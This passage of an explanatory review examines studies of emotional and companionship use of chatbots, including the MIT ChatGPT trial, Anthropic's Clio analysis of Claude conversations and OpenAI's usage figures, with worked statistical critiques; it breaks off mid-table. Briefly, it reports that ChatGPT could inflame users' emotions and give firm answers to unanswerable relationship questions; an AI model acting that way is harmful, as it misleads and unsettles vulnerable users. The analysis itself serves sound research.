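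In October 2025, Fang and colleagues revised their report, which the MIT Media Lab now lists as *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. In the new abstract, they report no significant effects of the assigned conditions on any of the four outcomes. This replaces the more complicated results from March, so news reports and papers that cite the trial as evidence that voice is beneficial are out of date.

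The trial could still have missed a modest effect. About 327 people used each version of ChatGPT. With groups of that size, a simple comparison of two versions has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.22 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's scores vary). It would often miss smaller differences. It could also miss a large effect on a few people. If the engaging voice raised dependence by a full standard deviation in one user out of 20 and didn't affect the rest, the group's average would rise by only 0.05 standard deviations.

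Conversations contained more affective cues when participants were assigned personal topics. ChatGPT also produced more of these cues with the engaging personality than with the neutral one, although users did not clearly do the same. The conditions changed how emotional the conversations were, but the team detected no resulting change in loneliness, socialization, dependence or problematic use. An increase in affective cues after a new model's release therefore doesn't necessarily mean that users are worse off, at least within a month.

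### Time spent with ChatGPT

Fang and colleagues found consistently worse outcomes among participants who used the chatbot more, whatever their assigned condition. This is the trial's best-known finding, but it is a correlation, because participants chose how long to use the chatbot beyond the required five minutes.

Most participants stayed close to the minimum of 140 minutes over the whole study, and a few went far beyond it. Phang and colleagues divided participants into ten equal groups by total time. The groups with the most use had statistically significant decreases in socialization and increases in emotional dependence and problematic use. Each group contained only about 98 people.

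For socialization, the correlation between time spent and change over the study was r = −0.217. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight line based on the other can account for:

(−0.217)² ≈ 0.047

Time spent accounts for about 5% of the variation in how participants' socialization changed. The rest reflects everything else that happened to them and random error in the questionnaire.

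If both quantities followed a bell curve, this correlation would mean that about 57% of people with above-average use had a worse-than-average change in socialization, compared with 43% of people with below-average use. Actual use was very lopsided, so these percentages only give a sense of scale. With a difference this small, hours of use can't identify which people are struggling. But ChatGPT has so many users that if time spent caused even a small loss of contact with other people, the total loss could be large.

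Heavier ChatGPT use may not cause people to socialize less. A man whose girlfriend leaves him in the second week of the trial might see fewer people and also talk to ChatGPT more. His data would fit the correlation even if the chatbot did him no harm, or helped him.

A simpler version of this explanation is that people who were already isolated used ChatGPT more. They did, but the correlation between starting socialization and time spent was only −0.09, which corresponds to less than 1% of the variation. Longer use still predicted lower socialization at the end after Fang and colleagues controlled for each person's starting level. Isolation at the start is therefore unlikely to explain most of the result, but events during the four weeks or differences in personality still could. Participants who trusted the chatbot more and felt more social attraction to it also had higher emotional dependence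 and problematic use.

A trial could settle the question by randomly assigning people to different amounts of use, for example by limiting some to ten minutes a day and encouraging others to spend an hour. In the MIT trial, the engaging voice with no set topic was the most common condition among the top tenth of users, which hints that design affects how long people use the chatbot. But that group had only 98 people divided among nine conditions, so one condition could easily be the most common by chance.

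### Regression to the mean

Extreme scores tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, an effect called regression to the mean. Suppose a woman whose loneliness score is usually about 2.0 fills in the first questionnaire the day after a quarrel and scores 2.8. Four weeks later she scores 2.0 again. Her record shows an improvement of 0.8, but it would have shown the same improvement if she hadn't used a chatbot that month. This effect makes almost any programme look helpful to the people who start out worst.

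Its size depends on how steady the scores are. Let ρ be the correlation between people's first and second scores. If the overall spread of scores stays the same, the correlation between starting score and change is

−√((1 − ρ) / 2)

With ρ = 0.9, which would mean very steady scores, this gives about −0.22. Low starting scores would appear to rise and high ones to fall, even if ChatGPT affected nobody.

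In the trial, participants who started with little social contact tended to report more by the end, while those who started with a lot tended to report less. Phang and colleagues give the correlation as −0.069. They label it as a correlation with time spent, but their argument only makes sense if it is a correlation with starting socialization. They note that regression to the mean could produce the pattern, and the formula gives about −0.07 even when ρ = 0.99. All four outcomes had a negative correlation between starting score and change. The result therefore isn't evidence that ChatGPT helped isolated people make contact with others.

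Phang and colleagues also report that among participants with high initial dependence or problematic use, those with the engaging voice improved more than those with text. Regression to the mean should affect both groups about equally, so it doesn't readily explain the difference. But the "initial" scores for these two outcomes were measured after participants had already used their assigned version for a week.

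Because the trial first measured dependence at the end of the first week, it can't show how dependence changed during that week. If the engaging voice raised someone's dependence score from 1.2 to 2.0 in the first week, while it was new, and the score then fell to 1.6 by the end, the data would show an improvement of 0.4, although the person was 0.4 worse off than before the study. Waiting a week was sensible, since people can't easily report dependence on an account they have just received.

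### Who left, and what the rest were doing

Only 39% of the people recruited finished the trial. Some of the rest may have found the daily sessions tedious, but some may have stopped because they were uneasy about how attached they were getting, or because they disliked talking to a machine. If people left for those last two reasons, the final data would be missing people at both extremes of attachment.

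The conditions ended up with similar numbers of people, the smallest having 99, so no version of ChatGPT seems to have driven many people away. But people may have left different conditions for different reasons. If the neutral voice bored some people and the engaging voice unsettled others, those who remained in the two groups would no longer be comparable.

Paid participants with assigned topics also differ from people who open ChatGPT because they want to talk. Phang and colleagues expect that most affective use is voluntary, and that assigning topics and voices therefore reduced how much of it they could observe. They add that 28 days may be too short for meaningful changes in well-being. Both problems make the lack of significant differences between conditions less reassuring about people who have used a chatbot for comfort for a year.

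### The missing group without a chatbot

On average, participants ended the trial less lonely than they began it, but they also socialized less. Every participant used ChatGPT, so the team could not tell how much of either change ChatGPT caused. A holiday, a change in the weather or answering the same questions repeatedly could have shifted the scores. Phang and colleagues say that if they ran the study again, they would add a comparison group that used no chatbot, among other things.

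In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to use a companion chatbot or play word games for three weeks. They found no significant effect of the chatbot on loneliness or social health. This is some evidence against large effects in either direction over a few weeks. But with about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison would often miss a difference smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations.

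In contrast to the MIT trial, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), an earlier study of a week of chatbot use, found that participants who sent more messages had a larger drop in loneliness. The evidence is thin because the analysis was exploratory, its p-value of 0.046 was just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and the number of words per message made no significant difference. The finding also has the same weakness as the MIT correlation, since participants chose how much to write. Someone whose week was going well might have had more to talk about.

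*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a longer study, published in *Psychological Science*, that followed adults in four English-speaking countries for 12 months. The study suggests that lonely people may have been more inclined to seek companionship from chatbots, which may in turn have made them lonelier. If so, some of the MIT trial's heavy users could have been at an early stage of a process that takes more than four weeks to show. But a year of observation doesn't rule out other causes. If someone's life is slowly getting worse, that may both make them lonelier and lead them to use a chatbot more.

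## Anthropic's study of support and companionship on Claude

Anthropic's June 2025 study drew on about 4.5 million Claude conversations that people had started for their own reasons. Unlike the MIT trial, it did not include a survey. Anthropic found that 2.9% of the conversations were affective and that companionship was much rarer.

### How Clio works

The researchers used Clio, software that automatically sorts and describes Claude conversations so that people don't have to read them. Anthropic now calls it Anthropic Insights. *Clio*, the technical paper by Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, explains each step.

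First, a language model reads each conversation and extracts attributes, such as its topic, its language or the answer to a yes-or-no question. For written summaries, Anthropic instructs the model to leave out names, places and other identifying details. For example, if a man called Martin tells Claude that he hasn't slept properly since his wife died in March, the summary might be "The user asked for help with sleeplessness after losing a spouse."

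Clio then converts each summary into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning, so summaries about similar things get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means groups the summaries with similar numbers. Martin's summary would probably join a group about bereavement, even if most of the others there don't mention sleep.

Clio discards any group with too few conversations or separate accounts. A larger language model then writes a title and a two-sentence description for each remaining group, using a sample of its summaries and, for contrast, some from neighbouring groups. Martin's group might be titled "Cope with grief after losing a partner". Clio can also arrange thousands of groups into a hierarchy of broader topics.

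Finally, another model grades each description from 1 to 5 on how well it protects privacy, and Clio removes those that score too low. A description can apply to a few thousand people, for example, but can't point to a particular small company. In a test on 5,000 conversations, an automated check found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions. However, in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) recovered medical details from invented conversations on a local copy of Clio, so these layers reduce the privacy risk but don't remove it.

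Tamkin and colleagues also tested Clio's accuracy. They generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics, and Clio assigned 94% to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Human reviewers also checked a random set of summaries of real conversations and judged 93% accurate. The main failure was that summaries of long conversations about several things sometimes left some of them out. If a woman spends an hour on her tax return and then tells Claude that she has nobody to talk to, the summary might mention only the tax return.

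Clio is poorly suited to finding rare behaviour, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge. If a dozen people had developed an unusual and worrying attachment to Claude, their conversations would either form a group too small to keep or be merged into a larger one about loneliness. This affects the June study's lists of topics more than its percentages, which come from counting the labels the model assigns to each conversation in the first step.

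### From 4.5 million conversations to 131,484

Anthropic began with a random sample of 4,459,238 conversations from 6 to 18 April 2025, according to the study's appendix. All came from the Free and Pro versions of Claude's website and app, which are open only to adults. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small and inexpensive model, labelled the conversations.

The first filter removed conversations whose main purpose was to produce content, such as blog posts, cover letters, translations and non-interactive stories. Anthropic added this filter after a pilot study in which many supposedly affective conversations were requests for content such as advertisements for coaching businesses.

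The second filter kept conversations that fitted at least one of six categories: counselling or psychotherapy, coaching, interpersonal advice, companionship, romantic roleplay and sexual roleplay. In every category except sexual roleplay, most conversations also counted as interpersonal advice. A third filter removed roleplay with fewer than four user messages, since a shorter exchange is more likely to be a request for a story.

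This left 131,484 conversations, or 2.9% of the original sample. Anthropic's text gives few figures for individual categories, but the Tom's Guide article *New study reveals how many people are using AI for companionship* gives 1.13% for coaching. That figure makes sense as a share of the whole sample, but the article describes it as a share of the affective conversations. This can't be right, because Anthropic writes that most of those conversations centred on coaching and interpersonal advice.

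| Type of conversation | Share of the whole sample | Number of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| All affective | 2.9% | 131,484 |
| Coaching | 1.13% | About 50,000 |
| Companionship and roleplay combined | Under 0.5% | Under 22,300 |
| Romantic and sexual roleplay | Under 0.1% | Under 4,460 |

Companionship and roleplay therefore made up less than 17% of affective conversations. Using 2.9% as the share of conversations in which people treat Claude as a friend or partner would overstate that share by a factor of about six or more.

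The denominator includes the content-creation conversations that the first filter removed. If those made up 30% of the sample, affective conversations would be 4.2% of the remaining conversations. A company whose users wrote more cover letters would report a lower share of affective use even if its users sought comfort just as often.

Some borderline cases depend on the wording of the prompts. For example, a man might spend most of a conversation talking about his own grief and also ask for help with a personal letter to a friend. The conversation passes the first filter because the prompt lists such letters as an example of something that is not content creation. But if the letter is meant to comfort the friend, the second prompt instructs the model to mark it "other", and the conversation is excluded unless it also fits one of the six categories.

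The final sample also contains conversations that probably don't belong there. Anthropic found that some of the counselling conversations came from people producing clinical documents and assessment materials, apparently mental health professionals at work. The prompt excludes writing case summaries, so at least some of these look like false positives. Anthropic also notes that one group of companionship conversations, about problems in a romantic relationship, might fit better under interpersonal advice. Errors like this would overstate how common companionship was.

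The low figure for romantic and sexual roleplay reflects Anthropic's restrictions as well as what users want. Anthropic trains Claude to discourage such roleplay and prohibits sexually explicit content, so people looking for either have good reason to use other products. The figure therefore can't be used to estimate how common AI romance is in general.

### What people brought to Claude

Many people seeking interpersonal advice were going through a change, such as a career move or a difficult stage in a relationship. Coaching conversations ranged from job searches to questions about consciousness and the meaning of life. People seeking companionship often described persistent loneliness, existential dread or difficulty forming relationships.

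Anthropic noticed that long conversations sometimes began as coaching or counselling and turned into companionship. This is relevant to dependence because a person may become attached to a chatbot without having looked for a companion. Anthropic could observe this change only within a single conversation, not over months of use.

The category labels also don't measure intensity. A person who asks once how to make friends in a new city and a person who tells Claude it is their only friend could both fall under companionship. Anthropic examined severity in a later study of about 1.5 million conversations, but for different concerns.

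### What the agreement rates measure

Anthropic revised its prompts using WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, until people and Claude agreed on more than 80% of the labels. It then tested the final prompts on conversations that Claude users had agreed to share, for example by sending feedback or reporting a bug. Testing on new conversations is good practice because prompts often perform best on the examples used to refine them. Three raters labelled 11 conversations, discussed their disagreements, and then independently labelled 100 in total.

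The 84.3% agreement on the type of affective conversation comes from this test. Claude and the raters agreed more often on whether a conversation was content creation (93.9%) and on whether Claude had pushed back against the user (89.8%). With only 100 conversations, chance could move the 84.3% up or down by about 7 percentage points. The appendix does not explain how Anthropic scored partial matches, such as when a rater chose coaching and companionship but Claude chose only coaching.

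Even when agreement is high, there can be large errors in the 2.9%. The three invented classifiers below sort conversations into affective and other, and each flags 2.9% of a large random sample, as Anthropic's did.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B | Classifier C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Share of other conversations wrongly flagged | 1% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Precision | 67% | 33% | 97% |
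| Agreement with the correct labels | 98.5% | 97.8% | 98.0% |
| Real share of affective conversations | 2.5% | 1.2% | 4.8% |

A, B and C all agree with the correct labels about 98% of the time, but the real share of affective conversations is four times as high with C as with B. A validation set of 100 conversations would be too small to distinguish them. If 97 of the 100 were not affective, A would wrongly flag about one of those 97 and B about two.

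The pushback rate has a related weakness. Anthropic found that Claude pushed back in fewer than 10% of supportive conversations, usually for safety reasons, such as requests for dangerous weight-loss advice. If pushback was equally rare in the validation set, always answering "no" would have matched the raters more often than Claude's labels did. But pushback may have been more common in that set, since people often send feedback when they are annoyed.

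Feedback may also be a poor source of affective conversations. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) explains in a footnote that clicking the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button on Claude's website shares the conversation with the company. Users may be less willing to click after describing a miscarriage than after asking how to request a pay rise. If so, the validation set would have relatively few of the most private conversations, and the raters could not show how well Claude labels them.

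As with OpenAI's classifiers, measuring precision and recall would require people to read both flagged and unflagged conversations. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside institutions design their own studies using Clio, but Anthropic staff reviewed every group description before sharing it with them. This kind of access lets outsiders study new questions but not check whether conversations were labeled correctly.

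Anthropic checked whether its six categories were too narrow by separately asking Claude whether each of 116,015 conversations, excluding content creation, was emotionally significant to the user. Of the conversations Claude judged significant, 86% also fell into at least one of the six categories. The other 14% often involved medical information, dream interpretation or poetry analysis, which Anthropic had meant to exclude because it considered them requests for information.

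This is decent evidence that the list of categories has no large gap, but 86% is not the recall of the study's classifier. The same model answered both questions, so it could make the same mistake twice. If a woman writes "Sundays are long now" and Claude doesn't recognize this as loneliness, it may answer that the conversation is not emotionally significant and also leave it out of companionship, and the miss would not lower the 86%. Some exclusions are also debatable. A person who asks about a lump for the fifth time in a night is requesting medical information but may mainly want reassurance.

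### The rise in sentiment

Anthropic also examined whether people's messages became more positive or more negative during a conversation. It compared each user's first three messages with their last three, using only conversations with at least six user messages so that the two sets did not overlap. Claude rated the tone of each set on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive", and the researchers converted the ratings to numbers from −1 to +1.

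On average, people's tone became slightly more positive during coaching, counselling, companionship and interpersonal advice conversations. The most common result was no change, and the changes clustered around zero, with somewhat more rises than falls. No separate group of conversations became much more negative. Anthropic took this to suggest that Claude generally avoids reinforcing negative emotional patterns.

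Some press coverage claimed more than the study measured. The headline of eWeek's *Emotional AI?*, for example, includes the words "Claude Makes Users Feel Better". Anthropic instructed Claude to rate only the emotion expressed in the words and to ignore the subject, so "I feel such peace thinking about death", an example in the prompt, counts as positive. If a suicidal person's messages moved from anguish to calm about dying, the study would record an improvement, even though a friend reading them would be alarmed.

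Delusions could also raise the sentiment score, because someone who becomes convinced during a conversation that they have made a world-changing discovery may grow more elated. Anthropic states that it did not examine whether Claude reinforces delusions, so the rise in sentiment is not evidence that this risk is low.

The way conversations usually progress could raise scores slightly without any change in how people feel. Suppose a man starts with "I've felt like a failure since I lost my job", which Claude rates as negative, and later asks whether his CV should fit on one page, which Claude rates as neutral. His score rises by 0.5, but he may feel the same. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that people may present a problem early on and then discuss it in more neutral language. Polite thanks at the end could also raise the score.

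People also choose when to stop, so the analysis probably over-represents conversations that went well. If someone finds Claude's first reply hurtful and closes the window, the conversation is too short to be included, whereas one in which the person keeps writing until they feel calmer is included and ends more positively.

To see how much of the rise in tone comes from conversations starting with a complaint, Anthropic could apply the same measure to people asking for help with broken software, who also tend to start with one. If their tone rose by the same amount, little of the rise could be attributed to emotional support. Anthropic could also ask some users how they felt before and after a conversation, and again the next day.

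Errors in the ratings are a lesser concern. The sentiment classifier was right on 92.4% of one set of film reviews and 84.1% of another when it could choose only positive or negative. It was right on only 67.6% of tweets when "neutral" was also a choice, though Anthropic gives the best published result on that test as 73.4%. The tweet test is more relevant because many changes in the study were probably between neutral and a neighbouring rating. Random errors would mostly cancel out over thousands of conversations, but a consistent error would not, for example if Claude tended to rate long opening messages as more negative than they were.

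The result counts against the fear that people who bring their troubles to Claude typically express more distress as the conversation goes on. If this were common, the average should have fallen, or a second cluster should have appeared among the negative changes. But the result could still hide a serious problem in a small share of conversations, as could the averages in the MIT trial.

Expressed sentiment is of little use for detecting dependence. A person who feels better after every conversation may have more reason to come back, so someone becoming dependent on Claude could still have consistently positive scores. The researchers told reporters that expressed sentiment is a limited measure, according to Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot*. In the same article, the physician and researcher Eric Topol calls for large, rigorous trials of longer duration because short-term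 relief is not the goal.

### What 1.15 conversations per user shows

To check whether a few very heavy users had supplied most of the affective conversations, Anthropic calculated the average number of sampled conversations per user in each category. No category averaged more than 1.15. Anthropic concluded that a small number of power users did not drive its results, but noted that such users could still exist.

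The caveat is important because a random sample of conversations breaks up each person's history. Anthropic does not give its sampling rate, but suppose it was 1% of all conversations. A woman who had 100 affective conversations with Claude in those 13 days would appear in the sample about once, and she would look the same in the data as someone whose only affective conversation happened to be sampled.

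The average for people who do appear is slightly higher, because it leaves out those whom the sample missed entirely. For someone with n conversations and a sampling rate of s, it is

ns / (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

With n = 100 and s = 0.01, this gives 1 / 0.634, or about 1.6.

Here is an invented population of users with affective conversations, again with 1% sampling.

| | People | Conversations each | People in the sample | Conversations in the sample |
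|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light users | 10,000 | 2 | 199 | 200 |
| Heavy users | 100 | 100 | 63 | 100 |
| Total | 10,100 | | 262 | 300 |

The sample has 300 conversations from 262 people, an average of 1.14 per person, which is just within Anthropic's limit. The low average shows that no handful of individuals dominates the sample, but heavy users as a group still contribute a large share. They are only 1% of the people but account for a third of all conversations, both in the population and in the sample, where their 100 conversations come from 63 people.

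At a higher sampling rate, an average of 1.15 conversations per person could be evidence against a group of heavy users this large. If Anthropic had sampled 10% of this population's conversations, for example, it would have found an average of 1.5. Anthropic could make the figure much more informative by publishing the sampling rate, or by counting each sampled user's total conversations over the period without reading them.

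Anthropic's 2026 study of personal guidance handled repeat users differently. It started with 1 million conversations and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. This keeps frequent users from having extra weight, so the result is closer to a share of people than a share of conversations. But it also removes information about how often someone returns. A widower who talks to a chatbot every night would count once, the same as a person who asked a single question about a job offer.

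### Dependence and individual users

Anthropic acknowledges that the June study, which did not follow individual users, was poorly suited to studying dependence. The company also says it did not examine extreme patterns of use, or whether the positive conversations it found might lead to dependence.

Anthropic chose not to follow individual users largely to protect their privacy, not because of a technical limit. When it uses Clio to look for abuse of its service, it switches off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorized staff can link the results to individual accounts. For research on general use, Anthropic promises to look only at broad patterns and never at a particular person's behaviour. Many users would probably prefer this, even though it prevents the company from noticing when the same person asks for comfort many nights in a row.

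Anthropic later ran a study that followed individual users with their consent. According to News' *Intentional Claude users report higher well-being, Anthropic study finds* (2026), the company surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March 2026 and 624 of them again in September. It asked about their satisfaction with life, relationships, self-knowledge and sense of their own capabilities, and compared the answers with their use of Claude. Well-being had almost no relationship with time spent, number of conversations or how long they had been users.

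This differs from the MIT trial, in which heavier users had worse outcomes. But the two studies measured different things, and none of the four outcomes in Anthropic's survey measured emotional dependence. The survey also covered Claude users in general, many of whom presumably used it for work. If, for example, 110 of the 2,192 people in the analysis mainly wanted comfort, and the heaviest users among them were worse off, the overall relationship between use and well-being could still be close to zero because of the nearly 2,100 others.

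People who felt in control of their use tended to report higher well-being. Loss of control is a sign of problematic use, so this fits the idea that how people use a chatbot matters more than how much. But depressed people may feel less in control of most things, including their use of Claude, and Anthropic says it can't tell which causes which. The participants were paid volunteers, and the study had no comparison group of people who didn't use Claude, as Exame's *Usar o Claude faz diferença no bem-estar?* (2026) points out. Only 28% of participants answered the second survey, which raises the same concern about dropouts as in the MIT trial.

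## Why estimates of emotional use differ so widely

Published figures for emotional or personal use of chatbots range from under 1% to about 15%, with Anthropic's at 2.9%. The two that seem hardest to reconcile both come from OpenAI. In September 2025, its researchers reported that 1.9% of ChatGPT messages were about relationships and personal reflection. In November 2026, the New York Times reported that, according to an internal OpenAI document, users sought life advice in about 15% of ChatGPT conversations. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that personal use grew eightfold.

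### One message from each conversation

The 1.9% comes from *How People Use ChatGPT* by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), a general study of ChatGPT use that is separate from the four-country study of the same name mentioned earlier. The researchers randomly sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and picked one user message from each. Software removed identifying details, and then a language model, GPT-5 mini, assigned each message to one of 24 categories without any researcher reading the messages.

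The model also received up to ten earlier messages from the conversation, because a message like "10 more" is unclear without them. But it was told to classify only the last message, and to choose a single category even if the conversation covered several things.

The model put 1.9% of ChatGPT messages under relationships and personal reflection, 0.4% under games and role play, and 10.2% under tutoring or teaching. People sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so even 1.9% is about 50 million a day.

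Chatterji and colleagues describe the result as a share of messages, but their sampling makes it closer to a share of conversations. A conversation with 200 messages and a conversation with two each contributed one message to the sample. They adjusted for each day's total number of messages but describe no adjustment for conversation length.

Sampling one message per conversation understates the emotional share of messages if emotional conversations are longer than others. For example, 98 practical conversations with four user messages each and two emotional ones with 40 each contain 472 messages in total. The emotional conversations account for 80 of these, or 17%, but a sample of one message per conversation would put the emotional share at 2%.

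A later data series gives a hint that sampling affects the results. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers July 2024 to September 2026. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data*, it uses the same prompts as the 2025 study but a sample of 1 million messages a month. Signals puts information seeking at 18.3% of messages in June 2025, compared with 24% in the 2025 study. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, but it may be because people look things up in short conversations, which would count for less if Signals samples messages directly. Long emotional conversations would then count for more, and the real share of messages about relationships would be above 1.9%.

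The researchers also excluded users who gave their age as under 18, users who were not logged in, users who had opted out of letting OpenAI train models on their messages, and deleted conversations. People have more reason to delete a conversation about an affair than one about a recipe, so excluding deleted conversations probably lowers the figure somewhat. Excluding business accounts raises it, because their users presumably talk about work more.

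### Where a request for comfort ends up

The prompt defines the category "relationships and personal reflection" as discussing personal reflections or seeking advice on relationships and feelings. Its example messages for each category show how it would split affective use across several of them.

| Example message in the prompt | Category |
|---|---|
| "My wife is mad at me, and I don't know what to do." | Relationships and personal reflection |
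| "what should I do for my 10th anniversary?" | Relationships and personal reflection |
| "I want you to be my AI girlfriend." | Games and role play |
| "I had an awesome day today; how was yours?" | Greetings and chitchat |
| "Give me tips for reducing stress." | Health, fitness, beauty or self-care |
| "Compose an apology email to my boss." | Personal writing or communication |

The widower's nightly conversations could fall into at least two of these categories: relationships when he talks about his wife, and chitchat when he talks about his day. Wanting ChatGPT as a girlfriend is arguably the clearest case of affective use in the table, but the 1.9% excludes it. That figure does include the anniversary question, even though the person asking may only want a restaurant recommendation.

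Affective use could be higher or lower than 1.9%. Adding the 0.4% for games and role play would include conversations in which ChatGPT plays a girlfriend, but also word games and fantasy adventures.

The result depends heavily on what a classifier is asked to identify. Another classifier in the same study sorted messages into asking, doing and expressing, and labeled 11% as expressing, a far larger share. But expressing covers any message that neither asks for information nor requests a task, including a plain "ok, thanks", so the 11% is no better as an estimate of emotional use.

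### How well the labels match human judgement

To check the classifiers, three annotators at OpenAI labelled 149 messages from WildChat, the public collection that Anthropic also used. The researchers compared the model's label with the one that most annotators chose. They report the result as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

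A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The kappa between the model and the annotators was 0.56 for the topic of a message. If chance alone would produce 20% agreement, this means they agreed on about 65% of messages.

The annotators agreed with one another even less than the model agreed with them, with an average kappa of 0.47 between pairs. This suggests that many messages have no obvious topic. It doesn't necessarily mean that the model is a better judge than a person, because the researchers compared the model with the most common of three labels, which cancels some individual mistakes, but compared each annotator with one other person.

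The researchers merged the 24 categories into seven broad topics and tested only those. They put relationships and personal reflection under "self-expression", along with chitchat and role play. If WildChat had the same mix of messages as ChatGPT, roughly three of the 149 messages would have been about relationships, far too few to estimate precision or recall. The model labeled messages as self-expression less often than the annotators did, which is a reason to think 1.9% is too low, though perhaps not by much.

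### The internal figure of 15%

According to Clubic's *Près de 15% des conversations avec ChatGPT portent sur des conseils*, the reporter Kashmir Hill published the higher figure in the New York Times on 29 November 2026, using an internal document that an OpenAI employee had given her. In the document, requests for life advice made up about 15% of ChatGPT conversations. Nearly half of those, or about 7% of all conversations, concerned the user's dealings with other people.

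Infobae's *Uno de cada siete chats de ChatGPT pide consejos de vida* (2026) reports, citing a document, that OpenAI's model behaviour team had found problems with ChatGPT's life advice. ChatGPT could inflame users' emotions, and it gave firm answers to unanswerable questions, such as whether a partner would love them again.

OpenAI has not published the document. Clubic, Infobae and other outlets that repeat the figure give no period, sample or definition for it, and Infobae notes that it doesn't show how many different people ask for such advice or how often. The outlets also describe the "nearly half" differently. Infobae says those conversations were about conflicts with other people, while Sky TG24's *Se il chatbot diventa il nostro personal guru* (2026) says they were about interpersonal relationships. A request for help with a toast at a sister's wedding would fit only the second description.

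Life advice also differs from affective use. A person who asks whether to accept a job in another city may want comfort, or may only want help comparing salaries and rents.

Anthropic's 2026 study of personal guidance shows how broad such a category can be. It found that about 6% of Claude conversations sought guidance, roughly twice the 2.9% that Anthropic had classified as affective a year earlier. But most of these guidance conversations were about practical matters. According to Ámbito's *Cerca del 15 % de los chats de ChatGPT piden consejos de vida*, 27% were about health and well-being, 26% about work, 12% about relationships and 11% about money. Relationships therefore made up about 0.7% of all the conversations, a tenth of OpenAI's internal figure. Claude's users may bring it fewer personal problems, but OpenAI may also have used a much wider definition.

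### Could 1.9% and 15% both be right?

Part of the gap surely comes from the definitions. Many requests for life advice would fall outside the 2025 study's category for relationships. A question about poor sleep would probably count as health, and one about telling a landlord the rent will be late might count as how-to advice or personal writing.

In that study, how-to advice made up 8.5% of messages, while health, self-care and creative ideas, such as names for a podcast, together made up about 10%. For these categories alone to raise the estimate from 1.9% to 15%, about 70% of their messages would have to be requests for life advice. That is unlikely, because the categories also include questions about how to change a tyre or turn off a screensaver. The difference in definition probably explains some of the gap but not all of it.

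It also does less to explain the 7% on dealings with other people, since the 2025 study had a category for that. The unit being classified, whether a whole conversation or a single message, may matter more here. Suppose a woman sends eight messages about a holiday itinerary and then two about whether she has to invite her mother. Someone classifying the whole conversation could reasonably count it as seeking advice about a relationship. In the 2025 study, it would have counted only if the software picked one of the last two messages, a chance of one in five.

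If 7% of conversations contained such a request, and the requests took up 27% of the messages in them on average, the 2025 method would give

7% × 27% ≈ 1.9%

The two figures would then match without any growth. This calculation assumes that the internal figure counts any conversation that includes some life advice, which is plausible, but the press accounts don't establish it.

The wording of the classifier's question could also widen the gap. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that a model required to judge every conversation will do so even when the text barely supports a judgement. The 2025 prompt let the model choose "other" or "unclear" instead. If OpenAI's internal classifier had to name a personal problem behind each conversation unless there clearly was none, it might well have found problems behind ordinary requests.

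Growth in personal use may still explain part of the difference. Chatterji and colleagues found that the share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. But the Signals data show little sign of a later surge in practical life advice. Practical guidance, the broad topic that includes health and how-to questions, made up about 29% of messages in the 2025 study and, according to Search Engine Journal, 28.1% in September 2026.

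OpenAI's Signals data can't show whether conversations about relationships have become more common. According to the data dictionary, OpenAI publishes only the seven broad topics, so a rise in self-expression could come from role play or small talk. OpenAI could find out by applying the same classifier and definition to conversations from both 2025 and 2026. Until it does, the difference between 1.9% and 15% is poor evidence that emotional use has grown.

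### Surveys count people

Surveys usually give higher figures than conversation data because they count anyone who has used a chatbot this way even once. Nguyen and colleagues cite recent US surveys in which 10% of adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Among teenagers, 12% used them for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation. The 10% and 4% can't be added, since many people who use chatbots for companionship presumably also use them for support.

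These surveys include people who never use a chatbot. If half of adults used one, the 10% would correspond to 20% of users, so a survey of users could give twice the figure for the same behaviour. The surveys also cover chatbots in general, so they would count someone who confides only in a Replika companion, while a study of ChatGPT would not.

The word "advice" also widens the survey category. Someone who once asked a chatbot how to word a condolence card might answer yes, and so might someone who asks every night whether her husband still loves her.

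Surveys may also underestimate emotional use because some people won't admit to it. Chatterji and colleagues cite research suggesting that people underreport their use of AI because they worry about how it looks. This embarrassment is probably stronger for people who use AI because they are lonely than for people who use it for spreadsheets. A teenager answering with a parent in the room might be especially reluctant to admit it.

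In a 2025 Harvard Business Review article, by contrast, Marc Zao-Sanders ranked therapy and companionship as the most common use of generative AI. He worked from Reddit and Quora posts and online articles, which he collected and labelled by hand. Chatterji and colleagues argue that this probably gave an unrepresentative picture. People have more reason to post about a chatbot that helped them through a divorce than about one that converted kilometres into miles.

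### How a third of users can produce 2% of messages

The gap between a share of users and a share of messages can widen further when a survey covers a whole year. In July 2025, 700 million people sent ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. At a similar average of 25 messages each a week, a hypothetical population of 900 users would send 1,170,000 messages in a year.

Suppose that 300 of 900 users turn to the chatbot for emotional support, and that each has six such conversations a year, with 13 messages in each. That makes 78 emotional messages per person and 23,400 in total, which is 2% of all messages. Each of these users seeks support about once every two months and otherwise uses the chatbot for recipes and work.

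But the same two percentages could describe a very different population. Suppose that 290 of the 300 people each have only one emotional conversation all year, of ten messages. The other ten each send 2,050 emotional messages over the year, or about 39 every week.

| | Support spread evenly | Support concentrated in ten people |
|---|---|---|
| Users who sought support during the year | 300 (33%) | 300 (33%) |
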